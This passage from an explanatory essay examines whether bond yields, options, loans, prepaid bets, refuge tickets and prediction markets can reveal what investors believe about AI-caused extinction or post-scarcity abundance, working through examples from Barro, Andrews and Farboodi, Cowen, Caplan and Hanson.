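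Barro used this distinction to answer an objection to Rietz's theory. Mehra and Prescott, who had first drawn attention to the puzzle, argued in 1988 that if fear of disaster lowers interest rates, rates should have moved with the perceived danger of nuclear war, but had not. Barro replied that a nuclear war might halve output or end the world, and that the first risk lowers rates while the second raises them. In his example, the two effects cancel if the chance of the world ending rises by seven times as much as the chance of a collapse in output.

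The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory harder to test, since some mixture of the two fears will fit almost any movement in rates. The two fears also affect bond prices unequally. Because s × m can't be negative, no event can lower a bond's price by a larger fraction than the event's probability, but a collapse can raise the price by several times its probability. In Barro's example, adding one percentage point to the perceived probability of a collapse offsets the effect of adding seven points to that of extinction, so a low interest rate is weak evidence that investors dismiss extinction.

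### Extinction and abundance have the same price

Andrews and Farboodi describe a second outcome in which the discount factor could be zero. If AI led to a post-scarcity economy, in which everyone could consume without limit, an extra dollar would add nothing to anyone's life. The bondholder would be alive and the government might pay her in full, so s could be 1. But m would be zero, so s × m would be zero too.

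Their model treats both outcomes as the arrival of a date T, after which nobody's wellbeing depends on the assets they hold. The discount factor for a payment h years from now is

M = β^h × u′(consumption in h years) / u′(consumption today) if T comes later than the payment

M = 0 if T comes first

As before, β stands for impatience and u′ for marginal utility. The formula has no term for life after T, so a bond's price depends on the chance that T arrives before the payment, and not on whether abundance or extinction follows. In the ten-year example, the bond costs 67.5 cents whether investors see a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of unlimited abundance, or a 5% chance of each.

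A dollar might keep some value for people who live through a boom, because some things, such as land in a favourite place, might stay scarce however good the machines were. This would barely affect bond prices. In the earlier example of a tenfold boom, a dollar kept only a hundredth of its usual value. With a 10% chance of such a boom, the bond costs 67.6 cents, less than a tenth of a cent more than with the same chance of extinction. An analyst could never detect that difference in the market.

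Barro describes another event with the same effect on prices, a general default that voids everyone's property claims and gives the assets to new owners at random. Total consumption doesn't change, and a dollar is as useful as before, but a bond bought beforehand pays nothing. Here s is zero, and investors who fear the event demand the same higher return as those who fear the end of the world. A transformative change in society could plausibly cause something like this, so a rise in yields might reflect doubts about property rights as well as expectations of abundance or extinction.

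If the default spared some assets, their prices could show that investors expected it. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts would have held up better than shares or government debt during the world wars. An investor who feared for her bonds might therefore buy gold. But gold would be no better than a bond if she expected extinction or unlimited abundance.

### A ratio that cancels the risk

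Since the price of one bond mixes this risk with everything else investors expect, Andrews and Farboodi compare two claims that pay on the same date. Let z be the chance that the discount factor will be zero on that date, and let Y be the payment on one of the claims. Its price is an average over the cases where the discount factor M is positive and the cases where it is zero:

price of Y = (1 − z) × E(M·Y, given M > 0) + z × 0

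The second term vanishes. The price of a second claim, with payment Y′, has the same form, so dividing one by the other gives

price of Y / price of Y′ = E(M·Y, given M > 0) / E(M·Y′, given M > 0)

The factor 1 − z has cancelled. The ratio depends only on what investors expect if money still matters when the claims fall due.

Andrews and Farboodi apply this to an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity. Suppose that, without the risk of a zero discount factor, the TIPS would cost 75 cents. The ordinary bond would cost less, 61 cents, because inflation will reduce what the dollar it pays can buy.

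| Chance that M is zero | TIPS | Ordinary Treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0 cents | 61.0 cents | 0.813 |
| 10% | 67.5 cents | 54.9 cents | 0.813 |
| 20% | 60.0 cents | 48.8 cents | 0.813 |

Both prices fall by a fifth between the first row and the last, and the ratio stays put. For zero-coupon bonds lasting h years, it can be calculated from the two yields:

ratio = ((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

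This is another way to express break-even inflation, the gap between the two yields. The test is therefore whether break-even inflation changes when news about AI arrives. If it does, as Andrews and Farboodi find for long maturities, a change in z can't fully explain the movement in yields. Investors must also have changed their minds about inflation or something else in the world where money still matters.

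If break-even inflation had stayed the same while yields moved, the result would have been less informative, because a change in either z or expected growth could have caused it. When people expect to be richer and see no connection between growth and inflation, the prices of both bonds fall in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. A change in the ratio does not prove that z was constant either, since z may have changed too.

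The two claims must mature on the same date, because the risk builds up over time. If T has a 10% chance of arriving in each decade, a ten-year bond loses 10% of its value and a twenty-year bond loses 19%, so the longer bond's price falls by 10% relative to the shorter one's. Comparing bonds of different maturities can therefore provide information about when investors expect T, although ordinary changes in expected growth can produce the same pattern.

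None of these comparisons can distinguish doom from abundance. The ratio test removes the probabilities of both, and the price of a single bond reflects only their sum. A share or an option is also worth nothing to its holder once M is zero, whatever the reason. Two groups of investors who agree about everything before T would therefore pay the same price for every asset, even if they disagree completely about whether T will bring doom or abundance.

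In practice, investors who expect abundance and those who expect extinction may disagree about the years before the event. Those who expect abundance may think it will follow years of rapid growth, when shares would pay large dividends and people would still want the money. Those who expect extinction may think it will come with little warning. These different expectations about the years before the event could make prices differ, but an analyst could infer beliefs about the outcome from those prices only by first assuming which path leads to which outcome.

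## Can an investor who expects extinction profit before it comes?

A belief affects prices only if the people who hold it trade on it. An investor who expects extinction can't collect anything afterwards, so she needs a trade that pays while she can still spend the money. If ordinary markets offer such a trade and believers ignore it, they may not believe what they claim. Without such a trade, prices could stay steady however worried investors were.

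### The challenge to short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed people who expect extinction on this question for years. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he addresses effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and some of whom fear that AI will kill everyone. He asks why they aren't shorting the market (betting that prices will fall). He lists ten replies he has heard, such as that money is no use if the world is ending, and considers all of them wrong from the first step. He argues that doom must lower prices at some point, and that this will happen when people recognise the danger, before anyone dies of it.

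Cowen's preferred trade is a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price until a given date. A put with a fixed price far below today's market price is cheap and pays off only if the market falls severely. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. Cowen says most bad scenarios include an earlier catastrophe in which the holder can cash in.

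Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put at 70 costs $1. If a crash takes the index to 40, the put pays $30, so $10,000 spent on puts brings in $300,000. Spending $10,000 a year on puts for ten years without a crash loses $100,000. The buyer can therefore expect a profit only if she sees at least a roughly one-in-three chance of such a crash within the decade, with time left to use the money. If she expects AI companies to prosper until shortly before extinction, she could easily put the chance of extinction at 50% and the chance of this kind of crash at 10%.

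Many believers do seem to expect that. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI have mostly advised him to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia, or options that pay if the whole market soars. They think AI will transform the economy and may then kill everyone, and for an investor the first claim matters more. Yglesias concedes that it is a little embarrassing for them to have portfolios so much like an optimist's. But an investor can hold both Nvidia and Cowen's puts, so it is still unclear whether any trade pays specifically for expecting extinction.

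### Borrowing without meaning to repay

One possible way to profit is to borrow. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, she expects to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay the loan. She should want to borrow at any real rate below 100%. This trade works even if nobody else ever agrees with her, and even if extinction comes overnight.

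But she gains only the chance to spend more now and less later. Suppose an investor has thirty years to live and $3 million in savings and future earnings, and can save and borrow at a real rate of zero. Without any risk of extinction, she would spend $100,000 a year. If she thinks the world may end after five years, and her marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, as in earlier examples, her best plan is as follows.

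| Chance of extinction after five years | Yearly spending before | Yearly spending after, if alive | Gain, as a permanent rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $132,000 | $94,000 | 2% |
| 90% | $232,000 | $74,000 | 35% |

If she puts the chance of extinction at 50%, acting on that belief in the best possible way is worth about as much to her as a 2% raise. She'd have to be close to certain for it to change her life much, because extra spending soon adds little to her well-being and poverty in old age would be miserable.

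Interest reduces the gain further. A loan due in fifteen years stops being worthwhile at a real rate of about 4.7%, because the debt will have doubled by then and the investor has a 50% chance of having to repay it. Few lenders make large unsecured loans for that long. Homeowners can take out bigger mortgages, but they have to start repaying them the next month, and a lender who shared their fears would want much more interest.

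Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to fund philanthropy instead, such as research on AI safety. This addresses part of the problem, because a donor doesn't run out of useful things to buy as quickly as a consumer does, but credit is still just as hard to get.

Even people who make this trade reveal little about their beliefs through it. The woman in the table's first row borrows or withdraws about $160,000 over five years and then has no reason to go further, whereas a trader who expects a quick profit can bet a large sum and reinvest the winnings. An observer also can't infer much about someone's beliefs from low saving. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that most people who don't save for retirement simply fail to plan ahead, and that not saving makes as much sense for someone who expects a utopia where savings are meaningless as for someone who expects extinction.

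### Betting that real interest rates will rise

The other trade in the 2023 post, selling long-term bonds short, could be much larger. In theory, real interest rates should rise and bond prices fall once investors expect either extinction or very fast growth, since both give people less reason to save.

Suppose she does this with a thirty-year inflation-protected zero-coupon bond worth $100. If its yield rises by one percentage point, then with continuous compounding the price falls by

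1 − e^(−0.01 × 30) = 26%

and she makes $26. Against this she has to set the fee for borrowing the bond, plus any return the bond earns beyond the interest she gets on the sale money. If q is the chance that yields rise by a point while she can still enjoy the gain, and yields otherwise stay put,

expected gain = q × $26 − carrying costs

| Carrying cost per year | Cost over three years | Lowest q at which she breaks even |
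|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 | 12% |
| 3% | $9 | 35% |
| 5% | $15 | 58% |

This calculation doesn't include the chance of extinction. An investor might think extinction within ten years is 80% likely but see only a 10% chance that other investors will come to share her view in the next three years. At the lowest cost in the table, she would expect to lose about 40 cents on each $100 of bonds.

A bigger repricing makes the bet more attractive. If the yield rose by three points, the bond would lose 59% of its value, and at the lowest cost she would break even with a q of only 5%. Chow and colleagues have moves of this size in mind. They give the example of a fund of long-dated TIPS whose price falls by about 20% for each point on the yield, and multiply to get a fall of 60%. That overstates it, since the effect of each further point is smaller in dollars, and the compound figure is about 45%. (They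 note that a full calculation would allow for this.)

If yields instead fell by one point, the thirty-year bond's price would rise by 35%, and she would lose more than she would have gained from a one-point rise. Chow and colleagues accept that the trade has two risks. Yields could fall first and force her to close her position, or humanity could die overnight before the market has corrected itself. They argue that anyone who refuses the trade because of the second risk must believe both that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful almost at once and that traders are bad at foreseeing what is coming.

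The second condition seems too strong. A short-term profit depends on predicting what other traders will think in, say, two years. Traders might be excellent at this and correctly predict that most others still won't expect to die. Extinction also doesn't have to come overnight. If investors changed their minds six months before it, a believer would make a fortune but have only half a year to enjoy it, and she might have preferred to spend the years before that with her family.

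The investor may also profit without anyone coming to agree with her, because rates can rise for other reasons. The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.9% at the auction of November 2026. A rise of that size cuts the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by about 12%, so a short seller who took the advice would probably have been ahead. But expectations of tougher monetary policy could have produced the same profit, so it wouldn't show that investors had come to expect extinction or a boom.

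### How many believers would it take?

Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. They start with $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries, which lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that yields rise. A three-point rise would therefore cost holders around $2 trillion, a little over half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. With that much at stake, a modest number of wealthy believers might seem enough to correct the price. Chow and colleagues come close to this view when they describe asset prices, crudely, as a wealth-weighted average across investors. They use the description to argue that rates would still rise if only a small elite expected to get rich from AI.

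The same description suggests that if believers holding 3% of investors' wealth think the thirty-year real yield should be three percentage points higher, and everyone else thinks it is right, the yield would rise by 0.09 points. The ten-year real yield moved almost three times as far in four trading days in November 2026. To raise the thirty-year yield by a full point, believers would need to hold a third of the wealth.

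They could make up for their small numbers by borrowing to bet more. With positions ten times their capital, the same 3% might move the yield by 0.9 points, but a fall of about a third of a point in the thirty-year yield would wipe out their capital.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described the general problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In practice, a few specialists correct wrong prices, rather than the many small traders in textbooks who do so at no risk. The specialists invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. When a mispricing grows, a specialist loses money and clients withdraw theirs, so she has to close her positions just when their expected returns are highest. If she anticipates this, she bets less from the start.

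If a fund with $100 million of capital has sold short $100 million of thirty-year real bonds and yields fall by half a point, it loses $16 million. If alarmed clients then withdraw $30 million, the fund has $54 million of capital against a $116 million short position. To get back to its original ratio, it must buy $62 million of the bonds it thinks are overpriced, which pushes yields down further.

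Shleifer and Vishny's model has a final date when everyone learns what the asset is worth and the price returns to that value. Their specialists hold back even though they know this date will come. A manager betting on extinction has no such date. She may never be able to prove to her clients that she is right, and they will fire her if she is wrong.

An investor who expects extinction can do without clients by betting only her own money, but then she has less to bet. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post said that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where these arguments circulate. Another replied that the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

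A third worried about who would follow the first sellers. The first sellers might expect another 3% of investors to join them about six years before very powerful AI arrives. If opinion then stalls for years, the last investors to join hold a losing position, and no one sells after them. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join, which gives the first sellers less reason to start.

### Disbelief or a bad trade?

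Cowen suggests that people who worry about AI but won't buy the puts he recommends sense, deep down, that AI won't turn out so badly. Chow and colleagues similarly ask readers whether they truly believe in short timelines or only believe that they do. They mention one person who acted on the belief, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written publicly that he was short thirty-year government bonds.

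In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen responds to those who say that markets won't fall until it is too late. He argues that they are predicting their own failure to persuade anyone, and asks why they are convinced now if twenty more years of evidence won't convince a single extra investor. He adds that even a few years' warning would be enough to do some good with the profits, for instance by sending them to Somalia.

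This is a fair challenge to someone who expects a long and visible build-up. It is weaker against someone who thinks only five years are left, or that most new converts will have little capital. An investor could also expect many others to be persuaded but doubt that they will sell, since the trade is as poor for them as it is for her.

The commenters argued about whether investors had considered the question. One thought that trading firms' internal messages would contain no probability for transformative AI, and so bond prices reflected no view on it. Others answered that AI was all over the news and that people have a large incentive to look for important probabilities they have been ignoring. But that incentive depends on how profitable the trade is, and a firm that had done the calculations above might sensibly decide that forming a view on extinction wasn't worth the effort.

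Both sides cited Covid-19. Some forum members were preparing for a pandemic in January and early February 2020, and some people bought puts and made large profits when shares began to crash around 20 February. Defenders of the market replied that the crash began as evidence emerged that the virus was spreading outside China, and that only one participant in a forecasting contest that January had given the virus a better-than-even chance of killing over 10,000 people. Whichever side is right about the timing, the people who held puts made money because the pandemic became obvious to everyone and they survived to collect their profits.

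So not trading is weak evidence about whether someone expects extinction. It is better evidence that she doesn't expect other investors to act on the danger early enough to make her rich for a useful length of time. Fox makes a similar point about bets on AI in general: many of them make sense only for people who think a soft takeoff is likely, one gradual enough to leave winners a few years to enjoy the money. (Two people can also arrange a private bet in which the believer is paid in advance, but that requires a special contract.)

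### Buy when the missiles fly

Some professionals have drawn the opposite lesson from Cowen's. Art Cashin, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange for decades, liked to tell a story about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When he heard a rumour that missiles were on their way, he went to warn an older trader called Jack. Jack told him to buy on such news, because prices would recover if the rumour was false, and if it was true, everyone would be dead and the trade would never settle.

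Suppose the rumour lowers a share's price from $100 to $80. If Jack buys and the rumour is false, he makes $20. If it is true, he loses $80 that he would never have had the chance to spend. Buying is therefore better than holding cash unless the missiles are certain. The story is weak evidence of how traders behaved in 1962, because it is one man's favourite anecdote, but others have since used the reasoning seriously.

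In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%. He still advised clients to stay positive on shares for the next twelve months, because nobody's portfolio would matter after such a war.

Both men assume that an investor who bets on survival and is wrong loses nothing. That is true of the choice between shares and cash, but not of the choice between investing and spending. Jack had only minutes and could buy little with his $80 except drinks, but Berezin's clients had a year. At a 10% risk of extinction, a dollar invested has to pay out about 11% more if they survive to be as attractive as it would be without the risk. Clients who couldn't expect that had a reason to save less, however they invested their remaining savings.

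The advice also leaves out wars that some people would survive, and those survivors would badly need money. An investor who thought such a war possible would want insurance, which Cowen's puts might provide if the exchange and the seller also survived.

For extinction, however, Jack's rule works against Cowen's trade. The puts pay only if investors sell their shares once they see the danger. If enough of them reason like Jack, they will buy as prices fall, and a believer could collect very little even if she is right about the danger and everyone else comes to agree with her.

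## Can a contract be designed to price extinction?

Bonds, shares and puts are a poor trade for an investor who expects extinction, so several people have designed contracts for such investors. These contracts either pay out before extinction would occur or tie the payment to an event that people would survive.

### Paying the believer first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms leave little room for dispute, because the world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky also loses if someone deliberately uses an AI to end the world.

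Yudkowsky gains something even if he is right, because he can spend the $100 first. Suppose both men discount the future at a real rate r, so that a dollar in 2030, if they live to spend it, is worth 1/(1 + r)^13 dollars to them in 2017. If d is the chance of doom, the $100 and the repayment have the same value when

100 = (1 − d) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

which gives

d = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

At a real rate of 2%, the break-even probability of doom, d, is 35%. Yudkowsky should accept the bet if he thinks doom is more likely than that, and Caplan should accept if he thinks it is less likely. An outsider who trusted this calculation would learn only that Yudkowsky's estimate is above 35% and Caplan's is below it.

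She shouldn't trust it much. The lender also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay in 2030. If c is the chance that he does, given that the world survives, the 2 in the last formula becomes 2c.

| Real rate | Break-even chance of doom, repayment certain | Break-even for the lender, 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | refuses even at 0% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | refuses even at 0% |

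Someone may therefore turn down Caplan's side because they fear default rather than extinction. A commenter on Caplan's post suspected that the two risks were connected in Yudkowsky's case, and someone who expects the world to end does have little reason to save for a repayment. On the other side, anyone who discounts at more than 5.5% would take the $100 even if they were sure the world would survive. Yudkowsky gave a different, stranger motive in the comments, where he wrote that he was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets in the hope that the world would then survive. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about AI.

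Another commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. The bet is hard to distinguish from an ordinary loan.

Caplan says the bet is mainly that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. An inflation-protected bond yielding 2% would have turned his $100 into only $129 over that time. Both the bond and the bet are worth something to him only if the world survives, so as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, he should prefer the bet, however likely he thinks extinction is.

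The same comparison works for the borrower, who would owe less if a bank lent him the money at 2%. If many people traded prepaid bets, lenders would compete until the repayment was no larger than on an ordinary unsecured loan. The price would then reflect the same mixture of impatience, default risk and fear of extinction as any other interest rate.

Later bets have had much worse terms for the believer. In 2024 Vasco Grilo bet Greg Colbourn €10,000 that AI wouldn't kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn got the money in advance and owes €20,000 if he is wrong, which amounts to interest of about 21% a year. Grilo discounts at 5% a year and calculates in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he needs to expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment. He would expect exactly 60% if he saw a 40% chance of extinction and trusted Colbourn completely, or if he saw no chance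 of extinction and a 40% chance of default.

Commenters on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he could borrow more cheaply, or donate his own money to PauseAI, the campaign he wanted to fund. He replied that he could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise. They also discussed collateral, which protects the lender but defeats the purpose of the bet. A believer who sets aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before extinction than he would without the bet.

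Colbourn has since accepted Caplan's terms too. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn received $250 in 2026 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. With less than four years to wait, the break-even chance of doom at a 2% real rate is about 46%.

### A ticket to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that would stay valuable as close as possible to the end of the world. In *Refuge Markets* he imagines a shelter in a mine, with years of food and power. It would house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and would open every six months for supplies and newcomers. A refuge ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a stated period. Organisers would auction the tickets years ahead, and owners could resell them.

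A buyer pays money for the ticket and, in a disaster, gets a better chance of surviving. She would want this even if every bank had failed, so she has a reason to pay more today when she thinks a disaster is more likely.

Hanson pairs each refuge with a holiday resort and makes some tickets valid only if a particular event has happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose an ordinary resort ticket costs $2,000 and one that is valid only after such a break costs $100. The chance of a break is then about 5%. Suppose also that a refuge ticket with the same condition costs $600, and that people would enjoy the mine as much as the resort if nothing went wrong. The extra $500, divided by 5%, means that buyers would pay $10,000 for the shelter's protection once relations had broken down. This sum should equal

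chance of disaster × rise in the holder's chance of survival × what she would pay to survive

If the shelter raises her chance of survival by 50 percentage points and she would pay $1 million to live, the ticket price implies a 2% chance of disaster after a break. If she would pay $10 million, it implies 0.2%. Nobody knows well how much the shelter improves survival or how much buyers would pay to live, which depends on how rich they are and how much they want to live in a ruined world. Comparing ticket prices over time would be more reliable, since a sudden rise probably means buyers see more danger.

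Hanson accepts that ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so someone would have to subsidise the refuge. A reader raised the harder problem that people in power would confiscate the tickets if the two countries were about to break off relations. Buyers who foresaw this would pay less, so prices would understate the danger, especially in the scenarios where shelter mattered most.

Even with secure tickets, the price reflects only disasters that people in the shelter would survive. A ticket is useless against an AI that would kill the people in the mine too, so a low price could mean either that buyers see little danger or that they think no shelter would help. Hanson suggests building several refuges of different strengths to measure how severe a disaster people expect. Even tickets to the strongest refuge wouldn't price extinction itself, because they are useful only in disasters that leave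 someone alive.

### Who corrects the optimists?

Stuart Armstrong accepts that tickets like Hanson's might solve the problem of collecting winnings. But in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* he objects that a person who bets on a catastrophe still makes money only if it happens. Someone who overestimates the danger gradually loses all her money, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster, and even then only if the shelter honours its tickets and people without them do worse.

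Suppose the true risk is 1% a year and optimists, who think it is 0.1%, sell insurance against it at half a cent a year per dollar of cover. They are seriously underpricing the risk, but there is a 60% chance that fifty years will pass without a disaster, leaving them with all the premiums paid by people who were right about the risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz hoped that good forecasters would grow richer and so have more influence on prices, but in this case the bad forecasters would probably grow richer instead.

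Armstrong's objection is about learning from experience, and it doesn't remove the incentive to bet. A trader who knows that the true risk is 1% can still see that cover at half a cent is cheap, and if traders like her have enough money, the price will be about right. But she can't expect her rivals' losses to show in time that she is right.

His remedy is a market in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or an accident with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. People survive these events and they recur, so both optimists and pessimists lose money when they are wrong. To get from near misses to catastrophes, one needs a further number:

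expected catastrophes = expected near misses × share of near misses that become catastrophes

For meteors, the ratio of hits to near misses can be estimated from geometry. The Moon is about sixty Earth radii away, so of the rocks that pass within that distance at random, roughly one in 3,600 would hit the Earth (slightly more, because of gravity). Geometry can't provide this ratio for nuclear incidents. If a market forecasts ten serious incidents a century, the chance of nuclear war is about 10% if one in a hundred escalates, and 0.1% if one in ten thousand does. The market in near misses provides no evidence about which rate is right.

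### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

A forum writer who calls himself Scrooge McDuck tried a similar approach for AI on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet with a play currency called mana. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* he offers contracts on AI disasters with different death tolls, and suggests that the chances follow a power law, as he says they do for plagues and wars. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the death toll divides the chance of reaching it by the same number.

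Suppose the market puts the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people at 10%, and of one that kills at least a million at 4%. The chance then falls by 60% when the death toll rises a hundredfold. If it keeps falling at that rate, the chance of eight billion deaths is 0.7%. If the second price were 2% instead of 4%, the result would be less than 0.1%. A pricing error of two cents on a contract that pays $1 therefore changes the estimate almost eightfold, and errors of that size are quite ordinary for long-dated contracts on unlikely events.

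The curve may also have the wrong shape. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, argued that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the contract covers only the narrow range of disasters that leave Manifold able to pay. If the chance of extinction is 9% and the chance of a smaller disaster above the threshold is 1%, the contract is worth about a cent, the same as if extinction were impossible. Another user asked why AI would jump from killing no one to killing everyone. Scrooge McDuck doubts that anyone knows enough to be confident of such a jump. But a trader who does expect it has no reason to accept the extrapolation, and the prices of contracts on smaller disasters can't show who is right.

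Other designs use warning signs instead of deaths. Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* lists a market on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. It could pay out while there was still time to spend the winnings, but only if he foresaw extinction and announced it. Caplan has also bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if dramatic change comes by the end of 2044, which could include world output reaching at least four times an earlier level. Karnofsky doesn't have to predict the direction of the change, but he still can't collect if it kills everyone.

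### The nuclear detonation contracts

Polymarket briefly offered a precursor contract in March 2026. Traders could bet real money on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by 31 March, by 30 June or before 2027, and the price implied a 22% chance for the year. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported at least $650,000 of trading, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* put it at close to $1 million. Polymarket removed the page after a public outcry.

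Polymarket had run nuclear detonation markets since at least 2023. According to CoinDesk's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry*, traders had bet over $1.7 million on a version that expired in 2025, one contract had implied a 19% chance, and the earlier markets had all resolved to no. That record doesn't show that the prices were too high, because even if the chance were 20% a year, three years would pass without a detonation about half the time.

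Critics worried mainly about insiders. Several new accounts had just made roughly $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they happened. Inside information normally makes a price more accurate, but an official with a large enough bet on a detonation might want to cause one. Boyd also objects, in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* (2026), that even a bet against disaster treats other people's lives as a way to make money.

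American law makes these contracts hard to revive on a licensed exchange. The head of Kalshi said that regulated prediction markets may not offer contracts on war, and Gizmodo's *Polymarket Decides Incentivizing a Nuclear Detonation Might Be a Bad Idea* reports that US rules also forbid contracts that let traders profit directly from someone's death. Kalshi had taken more than $54 million in trades on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When he died, it paid existing holders the last price before the news instead of settling the market normally. If an exchange settled a contract on AI deaths this way, a trader who had foreseen the disaster would receive only the contract's last price before the news.

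### Rewarding forecasts before the outcome

An organiser can also reward forecasters now by comparing their forecasts with each other's. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with good track records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer she gets. On a question about extinction by 2100, she could be paid within weeks.

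If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her own best estimate is a good guide to theirs. But the rule rewards agreement, and people can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win only if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could win by all doing careful research and answering 500 million, or by all answering zero. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others must do it too to match her answer.

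Private evidence causes another problem, because a forecaster is rewarded for ignoring anything she thinks the other team won't find. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help less when people have read the same articles and still disagree. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 50%, and knows that most of the other team puts it near 1%, scores best by answering 1%.

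Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of highly accurate forecasters, and a control group received prizes by random draw. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

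| Prize depended on | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well on central forecasts as rewarding them for accuracy. It did slightly worse across the full range, which matters more for unlikely events. The panel's own prizes depended on what actually happened, so people were trying to match forecasters who had a reason to get the facts right. An extinction question lacks that advantage because both teams would be trying only to match each other.

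A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would change American Covid deaths. The teams' estimates converged, but reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so this is weak evidence that the estimates were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless recommends the method for existential risk, because ordinary tournaments give feedback too slowly.

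Later experts could serve as the judges instead. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* market will settle by a poll in 2100 that asks experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. In September 2025 it stood at 38%, with only 17 traders. Commenters worried that hindsight could bias the experts and that the poll can take place only if humanity survives.

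Suppose that in 2023 AI was equally likely to be easy to control, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 60% risk. The right estimate in 2023 would have been the average, 31%. Survivors would probably find themselves in the easy case, because survival is more likely there. If the experts of 2100 knew which case they were in and reported its risk, their answer would average 19% across the futures in which people survive. They could avoid this error by using only what people knew in 2023, but a trader would have to bet that they will do so.

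### Extinction questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting platforms already publish probabilities of extinction. On Metaculus, which awards points for accuracy, about 1,700 forecasters had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) by November 2025. Far fewer had answered a narrower question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). The most popular question in *Markets by James Dillard*, a June 2026 listing on Manifold, was whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100.

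| Event before 2100 | Platform | Probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | Metaculus | 1% | about 1,700 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people | Metaculus | 2% | 76 |
| AI wipes out humanity | Manifold | 14% | 814 |

Extinction from any cause can't be less likely than extinction from AI, so the 1% and the 14% can't both be right. Metaculus's own forecasts have conflicted in a similar way. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, running from the arrival of advanced AI to the death of the last survivors, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by 2030. At the time, the forecast on Metaculus's direct extinction question was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100.

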